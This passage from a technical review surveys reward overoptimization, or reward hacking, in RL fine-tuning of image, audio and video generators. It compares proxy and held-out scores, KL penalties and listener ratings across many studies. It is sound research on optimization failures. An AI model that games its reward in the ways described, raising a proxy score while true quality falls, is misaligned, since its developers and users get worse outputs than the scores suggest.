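Penalty weights from different papers can't be compared directly either. A weight of 10 worked well for Deng and colleagues on Stable Diffusion v1.4, but the same generator broke down at that weight here. The two papers use rewards with different ranges and calculate the penalty differently. Jena and colleagues add up squared differences between the two networks' noise predictions, while Deng and colleagues use log probabilities. Deng and colleagues' code also averages these over the 50 denoising steps instead of adding them, so a weight of 10 is equivalent to 0.2 on the full sum. When they trained on HPSv2 and PickScore, they used weights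 of 0.00003 or less.

Jena and colleagues also prove that, without any constraint, the generator with the highest expected reward makes only the highest-scoring picture for each prompt. They call this reward hacking and conclude that it is unavoidable whatever the reward. The proof is correct, but with a perfect reward that picture would also be the best. The proof shows that a loss of variety is unavoidable, which can happen without any fall in the quality of individual pictures.

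To keep more variety, they propose using the original generator's predictions at the start of denoising and gradually switching to the trained generator's. This gave a better trade-off between reward and variety than the KL penalty. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people also preferred the results to those of plain DRaFT for both variety and quality. The team argues that early steps determine what kind of picture will appear, so a penalty applied evenly to all steps restricts the late ones for little benefit. SGPO does the opposite, keeping the generator near the original only at the late steps. Both teams report good results, so it is still unclear at which steps a constraint is most useful.

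### Does a KL penalty do more than stop training early?

In the original language-model experiment, a KL penalty affected gold reward much as early stopping did. Liu and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion for images. They trained SD3.5-M with and without a KL penalty on three rewards, then measured quality on a separate set of varied prompts. DeQA, in the table, is an automatic measure of image quality.

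| Training reward | KL penalty | Result on that reward | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text rendering | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text rendering | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
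| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

The original generator scored 0.63 on GenEval and 0.59 on text rendering. For both rewards, the KL penalty prevented most of the damage to picture quality and barely reduced the proxy reward, though training took longer. Liu and colleagues therefore say that a KL penalty is not equivalent to early stopping. In the PickScore run without the penalty, individual pictures kept their quality, but different starting noises gave nearly identical pictures in a single style.

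*dFlowGRPO* (2026) reports a similar result for a discrete flow model, which makes a picture by repeatedly revising a set of tokens. The generator reached 0.93 on GenEval after 3,300 steps with or without a KL penalty, improving at a similar pace. Most of the other scores were significantly higher with the penalty, so the penalty's benefit doesn't always require longer training.

The SGPO comparison of DPOK, which uses a KL penalty, and DDPO, which doesn't, gives weaker evidence. At about the same aesthetic score, DPOK had moved less from the original generator and kept more variety than DDPO. Its PickScore and HPSv2 scores were higher, but its ImageReward score was lower. The two methods also estimate the expected reward differently, so the penalty may not explain all of these differences.

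None of these results contradicts the language-model finding, because these studies compare generators at the same proxy reward, while Gao and colleagues compared gold reward at the same KL. Gao and colleagues also found that a penalty raises the proxy reward at any given KL, so a run with a penalty can reach a given proxy reward at a lower KL. At that KL, the run may have passed the peak in gold reward by less, or not at all.

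For example, suppose two runs reach the same proxy reward, one without a penalty at a KL of 64 nats and one with a penalty at 16 nats. With the RL coefficients from the earlier example (α = 0.6 and β = 0.25), their gold rewards are 0.64 and 1.01, respectively. The penalty looks very helpful at equal proxy reward, even though both points are on the same curve of gold reward against KL.

Testing whether a penalty changes that curve for images would require plotting held-out quality against KL for runs with and without the penalty. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) comes close. It trained FLUX2-klein-base-9B, another flow-matching generator, on several rewards at once and plotted the rewards and the KL divergence from the pretrained model. A moderate penalty reduced early reward hacking and improved the final GenEval 2 result without lowering the final value of any other reward. But the generator trained on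 all these rewards, so none can stand in for gold reward.

A penalty might help more with images, plausibly because GenEval checks objects, counts, colours and positions, so training on it does nothing to prevent drift in texture or lighting. A penalty discourages that drift while still allowing the changes that earn reward. In the language-model study, the proxy learned from comparisons of overall quality, so fewer aspects of an answer could drift without affecting the reward. The PickScore run fits this explanation, since PickScore is also a broad measure of preference and the penalty made little difference to the quality of individual pictures in that run.

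The penalty acts on path KL, which is only an upper bound on output KL. The penalty could narrow the gap between the two and make the plotted curve appear to change, even if the relation between quality and output KL stayed the same.

Developers may care more about quality at a given proxy reward than at a given KL, because drawing the right number of objects is useful in itself. The GenEval generator trained with a penalty also improved in six of the seven categories of T2I-CompBench++, a broader test with different objects and relations. Its score for two-dimensional positions rose from 0.285 to 0.545. But Liu and colleagues had to tune the penalty, and they still saw occasional reward hacking on some prompts. A penalty also discourages good pictures that the reference model would rarely make, and *GARDO* (2025) lists finding such pictures among the goals of RL.

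### A generator that works token by token

The most detailed evidence from an autoregressive image generator comes from Hong and colleagues, who trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro with RL for about 3,000 steps. They used four rewards in separate runs: HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt (ORM), and HPS combined with the detector. They tracked eight automatic scores during training.

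Training on a single reward raised some scores and lowered others, depending on what they measure. Training on the detector or on ORM steadily raised the score used as the reward, but preference, aesthetic and DeQA scores fell. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score, but the pictures matched their prompts less well. PickScore and two other general measures showed no consistent rise under any reward. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier but smaller gains, and the pictures were still over-saturated.

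The run on HPS collapsed shortly after 1,200 steps, so its plots end there. If HPS collapsed along with the other scores, the collapse was a breakdown of training, like DDPO's on 100,000 prompts. The overoptimization would then be the earlier stage, when HPS was rising and prompt matching was falling.

All four rewards led to visible defects, such as warped tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. The team then tested whether various scores could detect such defects in the 202 pairs of clean and defective pictures described earlier, counting a tie as half a correct answer.

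| Score | Clean picture higher | Tie | Defective picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

The detector seldom preferred the defective picture, but it usually gave both pictures the same score, so training on it does almost nothing to steer the generator away from defects. ArtifactReward, the team's own measure, is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. An automatic search tuned the wording of the question on about 200 labelled pictures, which may explain some of ArtifactReward's lead.

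These results also matter for the denoising experiments, many of which use HPSv2, DeQA, the aesthetic score or ImageReward as a substitute for gold reward. Even ImageReward, the best of these, scores the defective picture higher in almost a third of pairs. Visible defects could therefore accumulate before the held-out scores start to fall, and the true peak could come earlier than the peak in those scores.

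However, the trained versions of Janus-Pro were not worse overall than the original. On WISE, a benchmark that rates realism among other qualities, the original scored 0.355 for realism. The version trained on HPS scored 0.452, the one trained on the detector scored 0.410, and the one trained on ORM scored 0.475. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised realism to 0.576 but lowered the aesthetics rating from 0.612 to 0.547. HPS alone therefore improved realism, but clearly by much less than was possible.

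### Comparing the two kinds of generator

The main experiments differ in almost everything that could affect the curve. The last column of the table shows how well each one supports the weakest of the four earlier claims, that gold reward has a peak.

| Study | Generator | Optimizer | Proxy | Substitute for gold | Horizontal axis | Evidence of a peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | DDPO, PRDP | Aesthetic score | HPSv2, PickScore | KL weight | A fall only |
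| Jena and colleagues | Stable Diffusion v1.4, SDXL | DRaFT | PickScore, HPSv2 | Variety, other scores | KL, variety | Loss of variety only |
| Kang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | SQDF and others | Aesthetic score, HPSv2 | Prompt matching, variety | Proxy reward | A fall only |
| Yan and colleagues | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | SGPO and others | Aesthetic score | Several scores | Proxy reward | A probable peak |
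| Liu and colleagues | SD3.5-M | Flow-GRPO | GenEval, text, PickScore | Several scores | With or without a penalty | A fall only |
| Hong and colleagues | Janus-Pro | RL | HPS, detector, ORM | Other families of scores | Training steps | A fall only |

The two architectures behave most alike when trained on rewards that check for objects. SD3.5-M trained on GenEval without a penalty, and Janus-Pro trained on Grounding DINO, both got better at including the requested objects while their aesthetic and DeQA scores fell. The discrete flow model in *dFlowGRPO* also did worse on most other scores when trained on GenEval without a penalty. All three were trained with RL, but SD3.5-M removes noise from a continuous picture, Janus-Pro writes tokens in sequence, and the discrete flow model revises tokens repeatedly. This is fairly good evidence that a reward limited to objects does not prevent picture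 quality from falling, however the generator works.

The two main experiments don't show that quality falls at the same distance from the starting model or along the same curve. They used different prompts, base models and rewards, although both rewards, GenEval and Grounding DINO, rely on object detection. Their results also have no shared horizontal axis. One training step can move one generator much further than another, so Janus-Pro's collapse after 1,200 steps doesn't mean that it is more fragile than a denoising generator that trains for more steps before collapsing.

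Even with the same reward, the number of training steps before quality falls can vary. *ReDiF* (2025) used RL to train a version of Stable Diffusion v1.5 that needs 5 denoising steps instead of 50, and found that the start of overoptimization is "not a property of the reward alone".

Overoptimization also depends on details of the optimizer. PPO and GRPO are supposed to stop raising the probability of a good output once that probability has risen by a set fraction in one update. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) found that this limit works poorly in flow-matching models, because the measured probability ratios tend to be too low. Good outputs then seldom reach the limit, and the generator overoptimizes. Restoring the limit helped, but couldn't remove the reward hacking that comes from the gap between proxy and gold scores. Differences between a flow-matching generator and Janus-Pro could therefore be partly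 due to a faulty limit in the flow-matching generator.

None of the studies in the table goes beyond the first of the four claims. The clearest peak in an image generator is still the one Ban and colleagues saw in FLUX.2-dev, with AI models as the judges. The human votes in the other studies mostly compare training methods and don't show how quality changes over a single training run.

The other three claims depend on fitting a formula, and the known fits, including the one by Rafailov and colleagues, are all for language models. Jena and colleagues probably have the best data for a first attempt with images. They trained models at eight penalty weights for each combination of generator and reward, estimated their KL, and scored their pictures with both PickScore and HPSv2. Plotting HPSv2 against KL for the models trained on PickScore would give up to eight points per curve, but the runs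 that broke down would have to be left out. Both scores come from fine-tuned CLIP models, so they may share some blind spots despite using different preference data, and HPSv2 could miss part of the decline.

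## Evidence from audio and video generators

Audio experiments make it easier than image experiments to separate the effects of medium and architecture, because researchers have trained both token-by-token and denoising audio generators on similar rewards. Some researchers also asked listeners to judge the results. The video experiments described here rely mostly on automatic scores and on one denoising generator, Wan2.1-1.3B.

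### Music written token by token

In *MusicRL*, an early large experiment on music, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) trained Google's MusicLM, which generates music as audio tokens, using policy-gradient RL with a KL penalty. One reward was a quality score from a network that predicts how listeners would rate a clip's recording quality from 1 to 5. Another was the MuLan score, which measures how well a clip matches its prompt. The last was a preference model trained on 285,000 choices that members of the public made between two clips.

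Training on the quality score alone raised it from 3.5 to 4.6. The preference model's score also rose slightly, then began to fall after about 10,000 of the 20,000 training steps. This is the closest result to a peak in any of these audio studies, but the preference model is a weak substitute for gold reward. On new pairs, it picked the users' preferred clip only 60% of the time. Much of this disagreement may be due to differences in taste, since team members also agreed with the users in only 60% of 156 comparisons.

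The preference model was a riskier training reward. Cideron and colleagues report that the generator began to overoptimize it in under 2,000 steps, whereas the other rewards took around 10,000 steps to optimize. The MuLan score fell from 0.58 to 0.55, then dropped sharply as training continued. Removing the prompt from the preference model's input had hardly changed its accuracy, so its scores probably depended very little on the prompt, like those of the aesthetic predictor for images. Users might not have minded the drop, though, because they had preferred the clip with the higher MuLan score in only 51.6% of pairs, close to chance.

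*MusicRL* plots all three automatic scores against KL, but listeners heard only one checkpoint of each trained version, which the team had chosen by looking at the scores and listening to the music. Excluding ties, listeners preferred the trained versions to the original in 74% to 87% of comparisons. Their ratings show that quality rose, but not where it peaked.

Listening takes longer than looking at pictures, which may be one reason such curves are missing. Each comparison between two versions of the generator needed 303 ratings, each of a pair of 30-second clips, or about five hours of listening. Comparing ten checkpoints with the original would take about 50 hours. That is feasible, and the ratings could be combined with the KL values already available to plot human-rated quality against KL.

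In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) trained a small generator that writes piano notes as MIDI tokens. Software played the notes with a sampled piano, and the reward was how much Meta's Audiobox Aesthetics model predicted listeners would enjoy the result. Fourteen listeners rated excerpts from the original generator and from the one trained for 200 steps with a KL penalty. The trained generator's excerpts scored 1.22 points higher on a ten-point scale.

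The team then trained for 1,000 steps, and again for 1,000 steps with the penalty weight set to zero. Predicted enjoyment rose further, but the pieces became much more alike. No listeners rated these versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether individual pieces got worse.

By 200 steps, the predicted scores often exceeded those of professional recordings, including Oscar Peterson playing live and Ashkenazy playing a Chopin waltz. Jonason and colleagues sensibly take this as a weakness of the score. The scores also varied with the piano sounds the software used. Average predicted enjoyment for one batch of ten pieces ranged from 5.3 to 6.6 across these sounds, although the notes were the same.

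### Speech rewards and what listeners hear

Speech developers can easily compute a reward automatically by transcribing the output with a speech recognizer and measuring how far the transcript differs from the intended text. But this error rate captures little of the prosody, the pitch, rhythm and phrasing that make speech sound natural, so a monotone voice can still have a very low error rate.

Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, trained a token-by-token generator of Korean speech with GRPO. The reward combined a low character error rate with a measure of the probability a speech recognizer assigned to the transcript. They asked 27 people which of two clips had more natural pitch and flow, and computed Elo ratings from the 596 votes.

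| Version | Character error rate | Listener rating (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.90% | 1150 |
| GRPO | 2.20% | 754 |
| GRPO with a voice-similarity reward | 42.63% | 879 |
| DPO, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| DPO, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
| DPO, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |

GRPO produced the lowest error rate and the lowest listener rating, and its speech varied less in pitch. Under the usual Elo formula, the 396-point gap means listeners would prefer the original about 91% of the time. Adding a reward for sounding like the target speaker made training unstable. With this reward, the generator often failed to stop at the end of a sentence, which probably explains much of its very high error rate.

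The DPO versions learned from 200 human comparisons per round. Their ratings fell, rose and fell again, but this is weak evidence of a peak. If the votes were spread evenly over the nine systems in the test, each rating has a standard error of at least 30 points, so round 2 may not be better than the original. GRPO's deficit is far too large to be explained by this error.

A learned reward can fail differently. In *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to generate Cantonese speech that older adults would find easy to follow. Healthcare professionals recorded the same passages twice, once as they would speak to an older adult and once in the style of a news broadcast. The team used 89 pairs of recordings to train a reward model to prefer the first style, and combined it with a reward for accurate pronunciation.

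The professionals spoke slowly and paused often, and the generator learned to exaggerate this. After GRPO with a fixed reward model, the average clip contained 11.5 seconds of silence, compared with 5.4 seconds both before RL and in the professionals' recordings. The average rating from eight listeners aged 66 to 83 fell from 3.55 to 2.70 out of 5. This looks like the same extremal Goodhart effect that produces overly long answers in text generators, but with pauses.

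Neither the KL penalty nor the pronunciation reward prevented the failure. The syllable error rate rose from 9.9% to 11.6%. At those averages, the pronunciation reward falls only from about 0.71 to 0.67, so a modest gain in the style reward could outweigh that drop. Training stopped only when the combined reward had not improved for 1,000 steps, and a stopping rule based on the proxy reward can't detect that listeners' ratings have started to fall.

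Han and colleagues fixed the problem by repeatedly adding the generator's new clips to the reward model's training data, ranked below the professionals' recordings. The amount of silence returned to normal, and after a second stage with more varied text the listener rating reached 3.78, above the 3.45 for the professionals' recordings. A generator that outscores real speech therefore hasn't necessarily exploited a faulty reward. The small differences among the better systems are uncertain, though, because there were only ten clips per system.

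### Speech and sound made by denoising

*DLPO* (Chen, Byun and colleagues, 2024) compares penalties more directly than the other denoising studies. It trains WaveGrad 2, a diffusion model that generates the speech waveform itself. The proxy reward is UTMOS, a network that predicts listeners' ratings of speech quality, and the held-out metric is NISQA, a separately trained network. The table gives the average scores on 200 new texts.

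| Method | What limits the change | UTMOS (proxy) | NISQA (held-out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 2.90 | 3.74 |
| Reward-weighted regression | Nothing | 2.18 | 3.00 |
| DDPO | Nothing | 2.69 | 2.96 |
| KLinR | KL penalty inside the reward | 3.02 | 3.73 |
| DPOK | Separate KL penalty | 3.18 | 3.76 |
| DLPO | The original denoising loss | 3.65 | 4.02 |
| Real speech | – | 4.20 | 4.37 |

Without a penalty, both scores fell from the start and the speech became noisy. Because the proxy reward fell too, training broke down rather than overoptimizing the reward. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to uncontrolled movement away from the original model and contrast it with DDPO's success on images.

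The problem may come from the optimizer as much as from the medium. The DDPO update in the paper uses the raw score, without subtracting an average for each prompt. Deng and colleagues found that DDPO without those averages was unstable for images too. Good averages would have been hard to get anyway, because the first 160 rounds of training used 10,240 samples from a set of 12,388 prompts, so most prompts appeared at most once or twice.

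The runs with a penalty differ in shape. With KLinR, NISQA rose above 4 and began to fall after about 100 rounds, while UTMOS kept rising until about round 120. If those turning points are accurate, the model was overoptimized for a short period. With DPOK, UTMOS rose early on, but NISQA fell from 4.0 to 3.65 before recovering to above 4.0. Neither language-model formula can produce a curve that falls and then rises.

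Eleven listeners compared an earlier version of DLPO with the original generator on 20 texts. They preferred DLPO in 67% of comparisons and the original in 14%. Like the *MusicRL* ratings, these votes confirm an improvement but don't show whether or when it peaks.

In *FLOWSE-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a flow-matching generator to remove noise from recorded speech. They used DNSMOS, another automatic quality score, as one reward. DNSMOS rose from about 3.36 to 3.59 in roughly 1,500 steps, and they call the higher value "implausible". Training only on similarity to the speaker's voice, or only on similarity to the clean recording's content, raised the chosen score but lowered DNSMOS.

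A weighted mixture of all three rewards improved all three scores, and the team concludes that it reduced reward hacking. But DNSMOS still rose to 3.549, most of the way to the implausible figure. No listeners compared the versions, so it is hard to know whether the mixture improved the sound or exploited DNSMOS slightly less.

Wang and colleagues also found that DNSMOS rose faster when the sampler added more noise, which they attribute to wider exploration. A weaker KL penalty may also have contributed. Their sampler uses the same noise schedule as Flow-GRPO, so raising the noise setting from 0.2 to 0.4 makes the path KL of a given change in velocity about 3.6 times smaller. The same penalty weight would then constrain the generator less. The team plotted scores against training steps, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

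In *Investigating Group Relative Policy Optimization for Diffusion Transformer based Text-to-Audio Generation*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained TangoFlux, another flow-matching generator, which produces sound effects and other general audio. They tried three rewards. CLAP measures how well a sound matches its prompt, and the Fréchet distance compares a set of generated sounds with a set of real ones. The third, which the paper calls "KL", compares the categories that a classifier assigns to a generated sound and to a real one for the same prompt. This score is different from the generator's distance from its reference model.

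| Training reward | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Classifier mismatch (lower is better) | CLAP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 161.9 ± 5.5 | 1.028 ± 0.011 | 0.546 ± 0.034 |
| CLAP | 171.8 ± 5.5 | 1.060 ± 0.014 | 0.565 ± 0.033 |
| Fréchet distance | 157.7 ± 5.3 | 1.090 ± 0.018 | 0.553 ± 0.027 |
| Classifier mismatch | 167.5 ± 6.4 | 1.021 ± 0.018 | 0.559 ± 0.030 |
| All three | 158.8 ± 5.7 | 1.012 ± 0.019 | 0.567 ± 0.030 |

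Training on any single reward worsened the average score on at least one other metric. But only the classifier mismatch changed by more than the stated uncertainties, and only when the reward was CLAP or the Fréchet distance. The gains on the rewarded metrics were all within those uncertainties. Gu and colleagues also ran no listening test, so these results are at most mild evidence of a trade-off.

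### The same music rewards on two architectures

*Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that best separates the effects of architecture from those of medium. The team trained MusicGen-small, which writes audio tokens, and ACE-Step v1, a flow-matching generator, using the same prompts and a version of DPO for each. Each generator made six clips per prompt. They ranked the clips by a score, paired the top two with the bottom two, and trained the generator to prefer the better clip in each pair.

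Each run ranked by one score, either CLAP, Audiobox, or SongEval, which predicts how musicians would rate a song's aesthetics. On MusicGen-small, every run raised the score it used for ranking and lowered at least one of the others. Ranking by Audiobox produced the largest single gain and lowered both CLAP and SongEval. Ranking by a single score did not improve all three scores on either generator.

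The team also used audio-language models, which take both sound and text as input, to grade clips on seven qualities such as melody, rhythm and production. Ranking by these grades could improve all three automatic scores on both generators. This suggests that a narrow reward causes much of the trade-off, whichever architecture makes the music. The broader grades are still a proxy, and longer optimization could expose errors in them too.

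The two generators are well matched, but not perfectly. ACE-Step has 3.5 billion parameters, while MusicGen-small has 300 million. DPO can use exact probabilities for MusicGen's tokens but needs an approximation for ACE-Step. The experiments also compare finished models with their originals without measuring KL, so one generator may have moved further from its original than the other. A listening test covered only the original ACE-Step and one version trained on the broad grades, and two models are too few to show the shape of a curve.

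None of these audio studies plots listener ratings against KL. For token-by-token audio, the evidence for a peak comes from separate experiments, in which some listeners heard an improvement in music and others heard a decline in speech. No experiment had people rate both the rise and the fall in a single run. If the speech models followed the RL formula, those that listeners liked less than the original would be more than 2.7 times as far from it as the peak is. But optimizing for their rewards could also have made the speech worse from the start, in which case there was no peak.

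With denoising audio generators, listeners heard only an improvement, and the scores that fell were automatic. The audio results therefore bear on just the weakest of the four claims about generalization, that gold reward has a peak, and they support it incompletely. They don't test a formula, a trend in its coefficients or a prediction made before the scores fell.

### Video and the loss of motion

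Motion is a quality that video has and a single picture doesn't. Fast movement makes it harder to keep frames sharp and a person's face consistent, so a generator can often improve the frames by reducing the movement. A clip with no movement will be almost perfectly smooth and consistent.

In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) found that motion disappeared from the generated videos when they trained Wan2.1-1.3B with reward gradients. This generator denoises a compressed version of the video, called a latent, which a decoder then turns into pixels. Their reward model scored the noisy latents directly, so it could give feedback without decoding each video and before denoising was finished.

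The reward model was trained on preferences between videos and then held fixed. An extra loss term, the anchor, kept the generator close to real videos. VBench, a set of automatic video tests, measured the results. Dynamic degree is the percentage of test videos with substantial motion, imaging quality measures the technical quality of the frames, and subject consistency measures how stable the main subject's appearance is.

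| Training step | Reward (proxy) | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

The fall in dynamic degree means that 20 of the 72 test videos had substantial motion, down from 49. Imaging quality fell more slowly, mostly in the second half of training, while subject consistency rose. The proxy reward increased throughout, but the held-out scores for dynamic degree and imaging quality fell without first rising, though a brief peak could easily have occurred between the three checkpoints.

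A second run with a fixed reward failed differently. By step 500, the amount of motion had hardly changed, but imaging quality had dropped to 60.01 and a separate aesthetic score had risen. So the same kind of reward can damage different aspects of video in different runs. Without the anchor, the reward rose to about 0.95 within 20 updates. The videos began to blur by step 15, showed a grid pattern by step 24, and had collapsed by step 100.

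The choice of gold score can completely hide the loss of motion. In another experiment, Su and colleagues kept updating the reward model but left out some of their later safeguards. The average of six VBench scores was 81.4 for the original generator, 83.6 at step 300 and 73.4 at step 750, when dynamic degree had fallen to 19.44. Without dynamic degree, the averages were 84.1, 82.4 and 84.2. Someone who used only those five scores would conclude that the generator was slightly better at step 750 than it was originally, even though its videos had almost no motion.

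The six-score average rises and then falls, but this isn't the kind of curve that Gao and colleagues measured. The reward model changed during training, so there was no fixed proxy reward that could keep rising. The horizontal axis is also unusual, because the first 200 steps trained the reward model and left the generator unchanged.

### Why rewards on latents fail quickly

Su and colleagues give three reasons why a reward model that scores latents fails so fast.

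- **Latents are continuous.** Training can raise the score by changing many numbers slightly, whereas a text generator has to replace whole tokens.
- **No decoder stands between the generator and the reward.** The reward model scores the generator's internal representation directly, so a change can raise the score without improving the decoded video.
- **The gradient's path is short.** It passes through only one denoising step. The reward model also uses part of the generator's own network, so training the generator changes the features on which its score depends.

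These explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't test them separately. None is specific to video, because continuous latents come from the architecture, scoring without a decoder comes from the reward, and the short path comes from the optimizer and the shared network. An image generator with the same setup might fail just as quickly.

There is better evidence that the generator produced videos outside the range the reward model had learned to judge. In one fixed-reward run, generated and real videos became almost completely separate in the reward model's features, and the generated ones clustered in a high-scoring region. But the reward model was flawed even before the generator had trained, when it scored generated videos higher on average than real ones (0.666 against 0.551).

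The team also built four reward models from features at different depths of the network and counted how many updates the generator completed before dynamic degree fell below 30.

| Network block | Accuracy on held-out preferences | Correlation with imaging quality | Updates before motion collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 71.6% | 0.37 | 290 |
| 4 | 68.2% | 0.41 | 420 |
| 12 | 74.1% | 0.43 | 510 |
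| 8 | 76.4% | 0.54 | 850 |

The better a reward model's scores correlated with imaging quality, the longer it lasted. Held-out accuracy predicted this slightly less well, because the least accurate model outlasted the one from block 16. The pattern loosely resembles the language-model finding that better proxies delay the fall. But the comparison covers only four reward models and measures optimization in updates instead of KL, so it is only weak evidence for the third claim, that the coefficients change smoothly with the quality of the proxy.

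### Updating the reward model during training

The proposed remedy, CORE, retrains the reward model as the generator changes. Before each generator update, the reward model takes ten training steps on the generator's latest output. It learns to score preferred real videos above both generated videos and less-preferred real ones. CORE includes the comparison between real videos because a model trained only to separate real from generated videos would learn to reward realism instead of quality.

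CORE also changes the generator's goal so that training stops pushing for a higher score once a generated video scores as high as a preferred real video for the same prompt. This happened in 44% of generator updates. A fixed target score would keep pushing the generator even when the reward model's scores barely separated good videos from bad. Another term keeps the features of the generated and real videos similar, and the original anchor remains.

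In the main result, dynamic degree rose from 68.06 to 86.72 and the average of the six scores rose from 81.4 to 84.1. Imaging quality fell from 67.91 to 64.40, and subject consistency fell from 96.35 to 92.89, partly because more of the videos contained movement. However, the appendix lists two runs with the same combination of goals that averaged only 81.0 and 81.4, no better than the original generator.

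Han and colleagues' speech method uses the same principle and has better evidence, since older listeners preferred its results. Both methods make the original formulas harder to apply, because α and β describe optimization against one fixed proxy, so no single pair of coefficients fits a reward model that changes at every step.

### Rewards on finished video

In *Step Back to Move Forward*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Wan2.1-1.3B generator with GRPO and a reward computed on the finished video. The reward was the visual-quality score from VideoAlign, a reward model that also scores motion quality and text alignment. Training with DanceGRPO raised visual quality from 2.48 to 2.72 and also raised the other two scores. Their own method, which revises some denoising sequences during training, raised all three scores further.

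This result looks much better than the one with latents, but the experiments differ in both reward and optimizer. The three VideoAlign scores also come from the same family of reward models, so they may share errors. A video may score well on motion quality with little movement, so VBench's dynamic degree would have been a useful check.

Wu and colleagues also treated Wan2.1 as an image generator by training and evaluating only its first frame. This allows a comparison with FLUX.1-dev, which they trained with DanceGRPO on the same family of preference scores. Both scores fell on FLUX, CLIPScore from 0.388 to 0.362 and PickScore from 0.230 to 0.227, but rose on Wan2.1's first frames, CLIPScore from 0.374 to 0.380 and PickScore from 0.210 to 0.216.

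FLUX and Wan2.1 both work by denoising, and both sets of outputs are still images, so two generators of the same kind in the same medium can differ in whether their held-out scores fall. One likely reason is that Wan2.1 started lower and had much more room to improve before any decline. On HPSv3, a newer preference score, its first frames began at 5.0, while FLUX began at 13.7.

The video results in these two papers include no human ratings, and the annotators in the *Diffusion-DRF* study described earlier compared only the finished model with the original. A human-rated curve for video would need many more comparisons, and raters should judge motion separately from the look of the frames.

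None of these video studies plots gold reward against KL. They show that held-out scores can fall while a fixed proxy reward rises, which is only half the evidence needed to show a peak. They also all use denoising generators, so they can't show whether a generator that writes video tokens would lose motion in the same way.

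## How step-by-step denoising changes the way rewards fail

A denoising generator could fail differently from a token-by-token generator and still fit the same formula. If it only needs fewer training steps to reach a given KL, the plot of gold reward against KL stays the same. If its peak is earlier or lower, the coefficients differ but the formula can still fit. A new formula is necessary only if the curve still has a different shape after rescaling by its peak. Researchers have proposed several reasons why denoising might matter, but many concern the optimizer more than the generator.

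### Samples that leave the original range

*Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how training can make a flow-matching generator produce pictures that the original model would not have made. The ideal solution to RL with a KL penalty changes only how often the generator makes each output, and never adds an output that the reference model couldn't make. But training a flow changes its velocities, so the same starting noise leads to a different picture. Realistic pictures occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values, and the paper treats this part as a thin curved surface, or manifold. A picture that has moved off the surface will probably look wrong.

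The paper's main theorem is about the picture generated from a single starting noise. It assumes that the surface is smooth and that the picture changes smoothly with the generator's weights. If a training update moves the picture partly at right angles to the surface, the new picture is off the surface for every small enough step size.

The proof depends on how slowly a smooth surface curves away from its tangent. On a circle of radius 1, moving 0.1 along the circle takes a point only about 0.005 off the tangent line, and halving the move reduces this to about 0.00125. But halving a training update only halves its right-angle component, so for small updates that component is too large to come from the surface's curvature.

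The theorem applies to any training loss, but it doesn't predict which losses produce a right-angle component or how far the pictures will drift. It also describes an idealized generator whose outputs lie exactly on a surface. A real generator's outputs are only highly concentrated near one, because Gaussian noise can take any value and a flow with smooth velocities spreads it over the whole space. In practice, drift means making pictures that the reference model would almost never make, which can raise the output KL steeply. Language models can drift in this sense too, because they give nearly every string of tokens a tiny probability.

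A toy experiment shows how bad the drift can get. The reference model generated points on a curved 3D surface that had two preferred bumps and a dispreferred dip. The team trained it with FlowDPO, a version of DPO that replaces log probabilities with the flow's prediction errors. In FlowDPO, a larger β keeps the generator closer to the reference model.

| β | In a preferred region | On the surface | Both |
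|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 41.8% | 88.3% | 35.6% |
| 100 | 43.4% | 88.2% | 37.7% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 92.0% | 0% | 0% |

Treating the second column as the proxy reward and the last as the gold reward gives a small overoptimization curve where the true reward is known exactly. Gold reward rises by only 2 points before it collapses. The experiment didn't measure KL, so it can't test a formula for the curve.

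The paper scores each method by averaging the last two columns. The best FlowDPO run scored 0.629, and the paper's own method, ThermoDPO-weighted, which adds a penalty for prediction errors on the preferred example, scored 0.899. But fine-tuning on just the preferred examples, with the usual flow-matching loss, scored 0.858. A flow can therefore learn the preference without leaving the surface, and much of the failure comes from FlowDPO's loss. That loss can decrease when predictions get worse on the rejected example, regardless of where the samples end up.

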